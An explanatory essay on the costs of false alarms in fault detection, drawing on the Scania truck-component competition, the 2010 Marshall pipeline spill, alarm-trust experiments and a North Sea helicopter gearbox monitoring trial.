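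Scania's experts set these prices. The highest price for each kind of error is the same as in 2016, though the part is different, so the prices look more like round estimates than averages from workshop invoices. Scania also altered the repair rates to protect confidential information, so the 142 failing trucks in the test do not show how often the part actually fails.

If the operator never flags a truck, the total cost is

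26 × 200 + 15 × 300 + 41 × 400 + 60 × 500 = 56,100

If it puts every truck in the most urgent group, the total is

4,903 × 10 + 26 × 9 + 15 × 8 + 41 × 7 = 49,671

*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2025) compares its own model with three earlier ones from the 2024 competition. The selected model has a cost of 37,733, and the earlier ones have costs of 39,123, 47,612 and 49,671. The last figure equals the cost of putting every truck in the most urgent group.

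*Towards Contextual, Cost-Efficient Predictive Maintenance in Heavy-Duty Trucks* (Carpentier, De Temmerman and Verbeke, 2024), the source of the 49,671 figure, reports that its best model ended up predicting imminent failure for every truck. The paper includes the flag-everything policy in its comparison and states openly that it was hard to beat. But a reader who saw only the list of costs could easily mistake 49,671 for the score of a working detector.

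### What the selected model does

The model that Dimidov and colleagues selected does distinguish between trucks, but not very well. Counting any prediction of failure within 48 steps as an alarm, its results on the test trucks were:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing trucks | 128 | 14 | 142 |
| Healthy trucks | 3,147 | 1,756 | 4,903 |

The model caught 90% of the failing trucks, but it also flagged 64% of the healthy ones. Only 128 of its 3,275 alarms were correct, a precision of 3.9%, or about 25 false alarms for each true one. Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings, since a truck that fails 50 steps later also counts as healthy.

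A truck picked at random has a 2.8% chance of being about to fail. That chance rises only to 3.9% if the model raises an alarm, and falls to 0.8% if it doesn't. The model is therefore more useful for deciding which trucks to leave alone than for finding the faulty ones. Compared with checking every truck, using the model avoids 35% of the checks and saves 11,938, even after counting the cost of the failures it misses.

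The fleet gets that saving only if it trusts the detector when there is no alarm. Military maintenance crews were especially reluctant to do this, and a fleet manager might be too, since 14 of the unflagged trucks were about to fail.

Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false positives turn predictive maintenance into a kind of preventive maintenance, with routine checks regardless of the truck's condition. They add that the competition gave no figure for how much a predictive system must save before a fleet manager would prefer it to routine checks.

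The prices explain some of the false alarms. In this test, missing a failing truck costs 395 on average, while putting it in the most urgent group costs about 5. At these prices, it makes sense to flag a truck as urgent when its chance of failing is above about 2.5%, and the average truck's chance is higher than that.

The costs also discourage fine distinctions between levels of urgency. Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X* that treating a moderately worn part as urgent costs at most 10, while treating an urgent case as moderate costs at least 200. A model that minimises cost will therefore put nearly every doubtful truck in the most urgent group. The model from Dimidov and colleagues put 3,052 trucks there, but only 51 were within six steps of failure.

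The way the model learned may be another cause. It flagged only 16% of the healthy trucks in its training data, a quarter of the rate in the test. Using SHAP, Dimidov and colleagues found that the most important input was how long the part had been in use. Short and medium times pushed the prediction towards imminent failure, which is odd for a part that wears out with use.

The likely reason is that the team trained the model on the last reading from each truck. For a healthy truck, that reading comes at the end of the study, but for a failing truck it comes just before the repair, which is often earlier. The model could have learned that trucks with long records are healthy. In the test, records stop at random moments, so many healthy trucks have short records and would look like failing ones. Retraining the model on records cut at random moments would test this explanation.

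### If the prices are wrong

Since the prices are estimates, it is worth asking how wrong they could be before the conclusion changes. Suppose that the model's decisions and all the other prices stay the same, and only the cost of flagging a healthy truck changes. False alarms account for 30,951 of the model's total cost, and everything else for 6,782. If false alarms cost k times the assumed price, the model costs the same as never flagging a truck when

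30,951 × k + 6,782 = 56,100

This gives k = 1.59. So if a needless urgent check cost more than about 16, rather than 10, it would be cheaper to do nothing than to follow this model. If it cost less than about 3.4, it would be cheaper to flag every truck. To the nearest hundred, the total costs are:

| Price of flagging a healthy truck | Never flag | Flag every truck as urgent | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
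| A quarter of the assumed price | 56,100 | 12,900 | 14,500 |
| Half | 56,100 | 25,200 | 22,300 |
| As assumed | 56,100 | 49,700 | 37,700 |
| One and a half times | 56,100 | 74,200 | 53,200 |
| Double | 56,100 | 98,700 | 68,700 |

Many fleets could easily fall outside the range where the model is cheapest. A check may cost very little if the truck is already in the workshop, and several times as much if the driver has to interrupt a delivery.

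The 2016 winner would still be worth using if a false alarm cost up to 34 times the assumed price, but the limit for this model is only 1.6 times. The 2016 detector was much better at telling faulty trucks from healthy ones, so it would waste little money on needless checks even if each one cost more. Whether a weak detector is worth using may therefore depend on an estimate of what a false alarm costs.

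### Better thresholds and other models

In practice, a fleet with different prices would adjust the detector. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X*, published in July 2026, describes a detector that is easier to adjust. Its neural networks estimate only whether a truck is healthy or at risk, rather than predicting one of five groups. A separate step then chooses the threshold that gives the lowest cost under Scania's prices.

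If the price of a needless check doubled, a fleet could keep the same model and raise the threshold for flagging a truck as urgent. With calibrated probabilities and the same mix of failing trucks, that threshold would rise from about 2.5% to 4.9%. The trucks that Dimidov and colleagues' model flagged had an average failure rate of 3.9%, so a typical one would no longer be worth checking.

Kim and Kim also choose a threshold by cost, but require their model to catch at least 95% of faults in the training data. A second stage then sorts the flagged trucks by urgency. The test cost was 36,314, about 4% lower than for the model by Dimidov and colleagues. But Kim and Kim's model recognised only 77% of the trucks within six steps of failure, compared with 85% for the Dimidov model.

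The lower cost might also be luck. Dimidov and colleagues trained ten versions of their chosen type of model, and the versions' test costs typically differed from the average by about 1,500, which is similar to the gap of 1,419 between the two studies. The most urgent group also had only 60 trucks, and one study's model recognised about five more of them than the other's.

Yang and Iqbal (2025), in *Cost-Optimised Machine Learning Model Comparison for Predictive Maintenance*, tested seven common algorithms on the same data, and a system in which three of them vote. On their test trucks, never flagging a truck cost 8.62 per truck and flagging every truck cost 9.88. Only the voting system, at 8.37, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, at 8.59, cost less than never flagging.

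These costs can't be compared directly with those of the other studies, because Yang and Iqbal's totals cover about 4,970 trucks rather than 5,045. In the full test set, never flagging costs 11.12 per truck, more than the other simple policy. Researchers therefore need to report the costs of both policies for the exact trucks they test.

The random forest classified 97% of trucks correctly by predicting that nearly all of them were healthy, but it saved only 0.03 per truck compared with doing nothing.

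The same thing can happen with other truck parts. In *Remaining useful life classification of ECUs in trucks*, a master's thesis on electronic control units in Volvo trucks, a neural network outperformed traditional models on every measure, yet it did worse than a naive classifier when the two were compared by cost.

### Costs that a fixed price leaves out

Scania's price for a needless check doesn't depend on how many there are, but a workshop has a limited number of mechanics and bays. Dimidov and colleagues' model would send in 3,275 of the 5,045 trucks, and it labels most of them as very urgent.

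If the workshops could check only 500 trucks before the most urgent ones failed, picking them at random from the whole fleet would find about six of the 60 trucks within six steps of failure. Picking them at random from the 3,052 trucks that the model labels most urgent would find about eight. Ranking the trucks by the model's scores might find more, but the competition's cost total does not depend on the ranking, so researchers have no reason to improve it for the competition.

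The cost of a check also depends on when it happens. *Planning Flexible Maintenance for Heavy Trucks using Machine Learning Models* (2017) describes how Scania moved from fixed maintenance plans, based mainly on mileage and calendar time, to flexible ones that can shift tasks between workshop visits. A check that can wait for the next planned visit adds only a little work. An urgent alarm may require a special trip, and 93% of the model's false alarms were in the most urgent group. Yet in Scania's table, a needless check costs 10 if it is urgent and 7 if it is in the least urgent group.

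These costs also vary by customer, so each fleet needs its own table instead of the single one Scania can publish for everybody. A late load of fresh food, for example, costs more than a late load of gravel. Automotive Fleet's *How to Finally Realize the Promise of Predictive Maintenance* argues that manufacturers often cannot see what a failure or a repair costs a particular fleet, so they struggle to say whether a driver should come in immediately or wait. The article promotes a commercial approach to the problem, but the point seems right.

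The competition's scoring also ignores how repeated false alarms would wear on drivers' patience. It counts one prediction per truck, whereas a detector in service would make a new one with every set of readings. The test trucks have about 39 sets each, so a driver could receive several false alarms in the period the competition treats as a single prediction.

If drivers ignored half of the alarms, the expected cost of Dimidov and colleagues' model would rise from 37,733 to about 46,900, halfway to the cost of having no detector. This assumes that drivers are as likely to ignore a true alarm as a false one, which is reasonable when the alarms look the same.

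Some rare failures do far more damage than a normal breakdown. The worst outcome Kharazian and colleagues describe for Component X is an unexpected failure by the road. The air-pressure system also supplies the brakes, so a fault there could conceivably contribute to a crash.

Suppose that one missed air-pressure fault in 1,000 leads to an accident costing 1,000,000 in Scania's units. That raises the average cost of a missed fault from 500 to 1,500. The probability of a fault above which a truck is worth checking then falls from about 2% to 0.7%. The accident rate would be hard to learn from past data. Even if mechanics had missed all 375 faults in the 2016 test, there would be about a two in three chance that none had led to such an accident.

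## The Michigan pipeline spill and experiments on unreliable alarms

People who have dealt with many false alarms may dismiss a true one, so false alarms can help cause missed faults. Scania's table doesn't account for this, because it gives each error a separate cost. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and leak alarms went off within minutes. The control room staff took them for false alarms and restarted the pipeline twice. They learned of the leak more than 17 hours after it began.

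The energy company Enbridge owned the pipeline, Line 6B, which carried about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day from Indiana to Ontario. Operators ran it from Edmonton, Alberta. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the events in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

### The leak detector

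Enbridge's leak detector, the Material Balance System, used a physical model of the pipeline rather than machine learning. The model included the pipeline's length, diameter, valves, pumps and elevation. It used live pressures, temperatures and densities to calculate how much oil should be flowing through each section, and the software compared this with the flow meter readings. If the difference exceeded a threshold, the software raised an alarm. A "5-minute" alarm meant a large leak, and a "2-hour" alarm meant a small one.

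The model assumed the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure drops too far, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. The model then stops predicting the flow accurately and can raise an alarm when there is no leak. Column separation is usually harmless, and operators can close the gap by pumping in more oil to raise the pressure.

A burst pipe also leaves a gap as it loses oil, and the software displays this gap the same way as column separation, so that display cannot rule out a leak. Enbridge employed analysts to decide what each leak alarm meant.

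### Seventeen hours

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Control room's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 pm | The pipe bursts during a planned shutdown, and three alarms appear within seconds | The shutdown |
| By 6:03 pm | A 5-minute leak alarm appears | Column separation |
| 26 July, 4:04 to 5:03 am | First restart, with repeated leak alarms | Column separation |
| 7:20 to 7:52 am | Second restart, with more leak alarms | Column separation |
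| 11:17 am | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek | A leak |

The first leak alarm cleared within minutes. Leak alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing, but two operators told investigators that once this one cleared, they stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall. The staff changed shifts at about 8 pm, and the new shift lead said nobody had mentioned the alarm.

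During the first restart, the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the line, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The pressure leaving Marshall stayed near zero. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". Company rules required a shutdown if column separation lasted more than ten minutes, but a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the pumps ran for about an hour.

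Before the second restart, a supervisor joined a call to decide whether the line was leaking. The analyst said that the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. But the same software had indicated the column separation, so the analyst was relying on one of its outputs to dismiss another.

Later that morning, a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought not, partly because nobody had phoned to report a spill. But residents had been calling emergency services about a strong smell since the previous evening. Firefighters had looked for a natural gas leak and found none.

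The pipeline released about 843,444 gallons of oil, 81% of which Enbridge pumped during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By the end of October 2011, Enbridge put the cost of the clean-up at about $767 million.

### How far false alarms were to blame

In 2010, Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. The analyst on duty during the restarts said column separation typically accounted for three calls in five. Few staff had ever seen a real rupture. The NTSB concluded that their repeated experience of alarms caused by column separation had affected their ability to interpret the alarms during the spill.

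Previous false alarms had also weakened the ten-minute rule. Enbridge had introduced it after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when control room staff made the same mistake, blaming column separation and faulty instruments and continuing to pump for more than an hour. That spill released 1.7 million gallons. By 2010, according to one operator, staff were used to exceeding the ten minutes because pumping for longer usually seemed a reasonable way to close a gap in the oil column.

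But false alarms can't be the whole explanation. Line 6B itself had produced only three alarms attributed to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. The land there is also fairly flat, and column separation mostly happens where a pipeline crosses high ground. The staff could have looked up both facts on their own systems but did not.

The NTSB also criticises Enbridge's training and teamwork. Operators practised for leaks on a simulator without leak alarms, and they never trained with the analysts. Canada's National Energy Board notes that the control room did not follow approved procedures. Better training might have prevented the restarts even if the false alarms had continued.

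Under the cost rule from the first section, even a slight suspicion of a rupture would have justified a check. Suppose that sending a crew and keeping the pumps off while they looked would have cost $50,000. If the check could have prevented the whole $767 million loss, it would have been worth making when the chance of a rupture was above about one in 15,000. Some oil had already escaped, so an earlier check would have saved less than that, but even if it saved only a tenth as much, the threshold would have been about one in 1,500. The chance was clearly much higher after the first restart, when most of the oil pumped in had failed to arrive.

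The same thing could easily happen with a learned detector. It also compares a prediction with a measurement, and its predictions also become unreliable in conditions missing from its training data. The staff at Edmonton were reacting to an alarm that was usually false and gave no cause. It would have made little difference to them whether the prediction behind it came from equations or a neural network.

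The Marshall spill also suggests a risk in detectors that report when conditions are outside their range, like the one by Mohammadi and colleagues. Such a report should make people look for other evidence, but they may use it to dismiss the alarm instead. The analyst at Edmonton knew that the software was unreliable in these conditions and treated that as a reason to dismiss the alarm.

### How well leak detectors perform

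Kiefner and Associates' *Leak Detection Study* (2012), commissioned by the US pipeline regulator, reviewed leaks and the systems meant to find them. It counted 197 releases of hazardous liquids along pipeline routes. According to a summary by Atmos (2014), a company that sells leak detection, most of the leaks from January 2010 to July 2012 were on pipelines with very basic computerised leak detection or none. A few liquid pipelines had more sophisticated models, but many of these failed to detect the leaks. Atmos says the study blamed false alarms and a loss of sensitivity while the flow was changing. Both were also problems at Marshall.

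Two industry associations criticized a draft of the study for not examining each incident closely enough to tell whether a leak detection system would have helped (API/AOPL, 2012). This matters because any official figure on the share of leaks that such systems catch will make them look worse than they are if it includes pipelines that had no system.

Future figures should be easier to interpret. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's pipeline regulator, says all pipelines carrying hazardous liquids now need an effective leak detection system. Those built before October 2019 had until October 2024 to comply.

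Machine learning doesn't seem to have solved the problem of false alarms in leak detection. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) re-examines a detector for pipes that carry liquid and gas together. Under operating conditions that were not in its training data, the detector raised false alarms in 34.1% of the time windows without a leak and missed the leak in 10.2% of the windows that had one. At those rates, if one window in 1,000 contained a leak, the detector would raise about 380 false alarms for each true one.

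The audit warns against applying these rates directly to a working pipeline. It also found that a neural network with similar overall accuracy had a false-alarm rate of 16.4%, less than half the other detector's. An operator who compared the two only by accuracy would miss this difference, which control-room staff would notice most.

False alarms do less harm when people can check them easily. The United Nations Environment Programme uses a machine-learning detector to find methane leaks in satellite data, and its analysts verify the detections before anyone acts on them. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) reports that after 11 months of use, the detector still produced false alarms but helped direct the analysts to possible leaks.

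### An experiment with 32 students

Unlike an accident, an experiment can vary an alarm's errors while keeping everything else the same, so it can show how fewer false alarms would change people's behavior. Much of this research builds on Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on their silence. Ideally, a person's compliance would depend only on how often the alarms are right, and their reliance only on how often the silences are right. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, are among those who have tested whether the two are independent.

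The best-known test first appeared in a technical report by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and was published in a journal in 2007. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and to press a key if the gauge left its safe range. It did so in half of the 80 trials, each lasting 30 seconds.

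One group of eight students had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. In one of these groups all the errors were false alarms, and in the other they were all misses. The researchers told these students which kind of error to expect.

| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Faults without an alarm | Average time to report a fault |
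|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm system | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| False alarms only | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s |
| Misses only | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s |

Students whose system gave false alarms took more than twice as long to report a fault as students with no alarm system, and were worse at telling faults from normal readings. Students whose system missed faults did about as well on the gauge as those with no alarm system, and when their alarm sounded, they responded as quickly as the group with the perfect alarm.

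The false alarms also reduced reliance. In that group, silence always meant that the gauge was fine, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But their joystick control suffered even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Their tracking error averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. The misses group averaged 182, but the difference between that and 243 could be due to chance.

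Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses, because they reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduce only reliance. This may be because people notice false alarms more easily and come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Distraction is another possible explanation, since the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the misses group heard only eight.

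This is better evidence that false alarms slow people down than that they make people ignore alarms. The students who received false alarms still reported a fault after 93% of true alarms. They also had little to lose, and a fault occurred in half the trials, whereas an operator may wait years for one.

### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon also published a review in 2007 of how reliable an alarm or similar aid must be to be better than nothing. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

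Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis to decide whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough for controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured how large each difference was, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

The evidence that unreliable aids do harm was also narrow. All the negative results came from two studies by the same research group, one of which was the experiment with 32 students. Without those studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossover point.

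The 70% figure is also easy to misapply to fault detectors, because reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including the times a detector correctly stays silent. The detector in the first section's example was right about 98% of the 1,000 machines, so it would pass, yet only 4.5% of its alarms were true. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the aircraft tool, which passed if they counted a large set of correct silences and failed if they counted none.

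Researchers also looked for a minimum precision but found no reliable relationship between precision and performance. In one visual search task, people did better with an aid whose precision was only 23%. So a plant can't use this research to set a minimum precision for its own alarms.

### When people keep responding

A later analysis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), did find a link between precision and how people respond. It combined data from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For each percentage point that precision rose, the share of alarms people acted on without checking rose by about 0.74 points. When precision was lower, people checked more alarms themselves, which may be sensible if they have the time and information to check properly.

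Some of the experiments Schuler describes show that people are less likely to ignore unreliable alarms when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues asked people to run a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, some ignored at least 90% of them, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. When participants could check, far fewer ignored the alarms, even if checking took extra effort. But when the researchers made participants' other task harder, people began ignoring alarms again.

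The operators at Edmonton could in principle check an alarm too, but two staff members told investigators that they were not familiar with the leak detector's displays. In practice the operators depended on an analyst, so a single wrong interpretation by the analyst could make the check fail.

Other experiments contradict the idea that false alarms are worse than misses. Schuler cites one in which Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a warning system for air traffic that was right 75% of the time. The pilots did better when the system gave four false alarms for every miss than when the two errors were equally common. In another, by Gérard and Manzey, participants changed their behaviour more in response to misses than to false alarms.

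Results for drivers are also mixed. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had already received a false warning moved over more slowly for a later emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true warnings. Two false warnings had no more effect than one.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. The paper also cites two simulator studies in which people complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In another study it cites, false alarms helped because people had learned to ignore the system and so were less affected when it missed a hazard.

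False alarms often make people respond more slowly or less often, but the size of the effect varies a lot. It seems to depend on how many alarms are true, how busy people are and how easily they can check. Most of these experiments lasted hours at most, so they provide little evidence of how someone responds after years of dismissing the same alarm.

### Adding dismissed alarms to the price

Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes the many false alarms in most safety-related workplaces to it. The approach makes sense if people answer every alarm, but when they don't, a lower threshold can cause the plant to miss more faults even though the detector catches more.

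Suppose that a detector raises T true alarms and F false ones in a year, and that the crew answers a share r of them. The crew can't tell true alarms from false ones, so r is the same for both. The cost of the alarms is

r × F × C_false + (1 − r) × T × C_miss

If r falls by a small amount d, the crew saves d × F × C_false on inspections and loses d × T × C_miss on faults that it would otherwise have caught. The cost therefore rises by

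d × (T × C_miss − F × C_false)

This is positive whenever the cost ratio exceeds the number of false alarms per true one, which is also when an alarm is worth acting on. So if the alarms are worth answering, anything that makes people answer fewer of them costs money.

Take a plant with 12 faults a year, where an inspection costs $1,000 and a missed fault costs $50,000. The detector catches ten of the faults and raises 100 false alarms, and the crew answers 80% of all alarms. The plant then considers a lower threshold, which would catch one more fault but add 40 false alarms:

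| Threshold | False alarms | Share of alarms answered | Faults missed by the plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 80% | 4.0 | $280,000 |
| Lower | 140 | 80% | 3.2 | $272,000 |
| Lower | 140 | 78.7% | 3.3 | $277,500 |
| Lower | 140 | 70% | 4.3 | $313,000 |

With fixed prices and an unchanged crew, the lower threshold saves $8,000 but reduces precision from 9.1% to 7.3%. If the crew responds as people did in Schuler's analysis, the share of alarms answered falls to 78.7% and most of the saving disappears. This estimate is rough because Schuler's figure is for acting without checking, and some people would check an alarm instead of ignoring it.

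If the share falls to 70%, the plant misses more faults than before, even though its detector is more sensitive. The drop from 80% to 70% costs $41,000, or $1,025 for each of the 40 extra false alarms, which is slightly more than an inspection costs.

Most plants would struggle to see this cost in their accounts. When the crew ignores a false alarm, the plant saves the cost of an inspection, so the detector appears to become cheaper to run as people lose faith in it. The loss shows up only when the crew ignores a true alarm, perhaps years later, and the plant will probably record that as human error. A plant could notice the problem earlier by recording what share of alarms the crew answers, and how quickly, each time it changes the threshold.

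## North Sea helicopters: five years of testing a learned detector in service

In 2002, engineers removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter after a chip detector, a magnetic plug that collects metal from the oil, gave a warning. Inside, they found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of the gears that carry power from the engines to the rotor. This type of crack doesn't normally shed metal, but by luck a second crack had released a fragment. The helicopter also had a system that monitored gearbox vibration, but it never raised an alarm, even though some of its measurements had been changing.

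Operators had been fitting these health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) to North Sea helicopters since the early 1990s. In a 1999 study, the research organisation SINTEF called them probably the most significant single safety improvement of the decade. After the missed crack, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) wanted to get more out of the same sensors, so it hired GE Aviation to build a learned detector and try it on Bristow Helicopters' Super Pumas.

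The work ran from 2004 to 2009. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) gives an unusually full account of it, including alarms that nobody could explain. The CAA based the account on GE's report, so the praise for the detector comes partly from the company that built it.

### Why the existing alarms missed the crack

Sensors on the gearbox casing record vibration, and software reduces each recording to a set of numbers called condition indicators. One might measure the overall strength of the vibration, and another its strength at the frequency with which two gears' teeth meet. In the existing system, each indicator had its own threshold.

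GE compared eight indicators from the cracked pinion with those from more than 100 other gearboxes. Only one indicator was unusually high, and it had been high before the failure too. Several were changing, which is also common in healthy gearboxes, partly because maintenance shifts the readings.

The existing system also had trouble with faults that were present from the start. It calculated its thresholds from a limited number of readings, so a badly built gearbox could end up with thresholds that were too high. Engineers normally reset the thresholds after investigating an alarm, which could stop further alarms even if the readings stayed abnormal.

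When experts looked back through the records of gearboxes with known defects, they could nearly always see the problem in data recorded before any indicator crossed its threshold. But nobody could examine the data from every flight that closely. The CAA mainly wanted a detector that would pick out the data an expert should examine.

### How the new detector works

GE trained the detector on past data from Bristow's European fleet, which had 15 Super Pumas at the start of the project. The detector covers the gears and shafts between the engines and the rotors, with separate models for each of 35 components.

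Most components have four models. Two use eight indicators and the other two use a different pair of indicators, because GE worried that a change in one indicator might hide a change in another. For each set of indicators, an "absolute" model compares the readings with the rest of the fleet, and a "trend" model does the same after subtracting the component's typical past value. A component that has always vibrated strongly may therefore be abnormal under the absolute model but not under the trend model.

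Before modelling, the software removes physically impossible values and any spike that lasts only one or two readings. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the healthy data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A single bell curve would fit badly because each gearbox tends to have its own normal. The model calculates how common a set of readings x is:

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)

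Each N is the bell-shaped density of one cluster, and each w is the share of the data in that cluster. A low p means the training data contained few readings like x.

Nobody knew which of the past readings were healthy. Many came from helicopters with faulty sensors or wiring that the existing system had not detected, and a mixture model will fit a cluster to those readings too.

Suppose that 92% of an indicator's readings cluster around 10, and the other 8%, from a faulty sensor, cluster around 20. Both clusters have a standard deviation of 1. Then p is 0.032 at a reading of 20 but only 0.016 at 12.5, so the model treats the faulty sensor as more normal than a gearbox with slightly high readings. If GE removes the second cluster, p at 20 drops almost to zero.

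In real data, a cluster can contain both good and bad readings, so deleting it may remove good data too. GE therefore started with more clusters than the data seemed to need, which made each one smaller. The software scored how well each cluster represented gearboxes in general and removed the lowest-scoring ones. Engineers controlled how much it removed by estimating the share of bad data. They would normally have chosen 1% or 2%, but chose 8% for these helicopters because instrument faults were so common.

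The model then gives every new set of readings a fitness score based on p. The lower the score, the worse the readings fit the healthy pattern. The detector raises an alarm when three of the last four scores are below the threshold.

This rule is good at removing isolated errors. If each healthy reading had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, at least three out of four would cross it only about four times in a million. But a loose sensor can produce bad readings for weeks, and the rule doesn't filter those out.

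GE tested the detector on the records of the cracked pinion. The trend model's score became clearly abnormal about 40 hours before engineers removed the gearbox. This shows that the vibration data contained a usable warning, but it is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle an unfamiliar fault, since GE knew about this one from the beginning.

### The 2006 trial

Bristow used the detector for six months in 2006, alongside the existing system. Each night, a computer in Aberdeen sent the fleet's data to GE in Southampton, and Bristow's staff logged in to a website to see the results.

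From June to November, the new detector raised 1,484 alarms and the existing system 1,381. The new detector analysed a few more components, so the rate per component was nearly the same. It raised about eight alarms a day across the fleet. GE had deliberately set sensitive thresholds. A few helicopters caused most of the alarms, which suggests that the detector was responding to lasting problems rather than random noise.

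The trial report describes 15 example cases. In six of them, only the new detector identified a fault, but five of those faults were in the monitoring equipment. One of the five was in a unit that processes the sensor data. When Bristow moved the unit to another helicopter, the alarms moved with it, which confirmed that the unit was faulty.

A broken sensor may leave a gearbox effectively unmonitored, so finding one is useful, but it is a much weaker achievement than finding a cracked gear.

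The sixth case was a possible gearbox fault. When GE ran the detector on data from before the trial, it gave consistent alarms from late 2005 onward. Bristow removed the gearbox in March 2006 because there was metal in its oil. Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, what the workshop had found inside, but got no answer. The metal may have come from a different part.

The new detector missed one fault that the existing system caught, damage to three hinge bearings in a tail rotor. Other helicopters had suffered similar damage after a change of grease, so the training data may have included enough readings from damaged bearings to make them look normal. The eight-indicator model may also have been too insensitive to a change in a single indicator. GE later added models that used only two shaft indicators, and these gave clear alarms on the same data.

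Two of the new detector's alarms were false or premature. One was for a gearbox on which the existing system had also raised premature alarms, though from different indicators.

Nobody can calculate the detector's precision or recall from the 15 cases, because the team selected them as illustrations. The standard for a correct alarm was also fairly loose. An alarm counted as correct if Bristow decided that the helicopter needed maintenance and if the readings returned to normal afterwards. An alarm that led Bristow to replace a healthy gearbox with unusual readings could therefore count as correct.

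Workshop reports on what was wrong with each removed gearbox would have settled many of these cases. Bristow obtained none in either trial for gearboxes removed because of abnormal vibration or metal in the oil. The CAA says the lack of such reports "seriously hinders" the development of better monitoring.

### Changes for the people using it

In the first trial, each model had its own threshold and its own scale of fitness scores, so engineers could not easily tell whether one gear's score was more worrying than another's. GE therefore converted the scores to a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1 and used a single threshold of 0.9 for all components.

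To make the conversion, GE used each model to simulate many extreme readings and compared new scores with these, rather than relying on the few extreme readings the fleet had produced so far. Most healthy readings get a probability of zero, which makes the charts much easier to read.

Despite its name, the score measures only how unusual the readings are, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that a gear is faulty. A healthy gearbox with a bad sensor can score very high. The missing workshop reports could have shown how often such unusual readings came from faulty gearboxes.

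GE also added influence factors, which, like SHAP values, show how much each indicator contributes to an alarm. When a score reaches the threshold, the factors add up to 1, so engineers can compare them directly. For the cracked pinion, the factors showed that several indicators were responding to the crack, which was almost impossible to judge from the original charts.

The third change was a daily report in which GE's analysts told Bristow which alarms to follow up. The analysts could also check Bristow's maintenance records to see whether an alarm had started just after someone replaced a part. GE offered this service because some operators have few people who can interpret vibration data, and many already have several monitoring systems to look after.

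GE also rebuilt the models with data going back to 2001, leaving out known faults. The new method gave each gearbox equal weight, so one with many recordings could no longer dominate the model.

### The second trial

The second trial formally ran for the first half of 2008, but Bristow and GE continued it until December. The alarm counts below cover almost the whole year.

| | Alarms in 2006 | Per 100 flying hours | Alarms in 2008 | Per 100 flying hours |
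|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 1,381 | 13.9 | 1,749 | 15.8 |
| New detector | 1,484 | 14.9 | 1,509 | 13.6 |
| New detector with a threshold of 0.98 | – | – | 587 | 5.3 |

At the 0.9 threshold, the new detector's alarm rate fell by about 9% between the trials and was 14% below the existing system's. By 2008 the existing system had an optional filter that required several abnormal readings before it showed an alarm. The table counts that system's alarms before filtering, so the 14% difference overstates the new detector's advantage.

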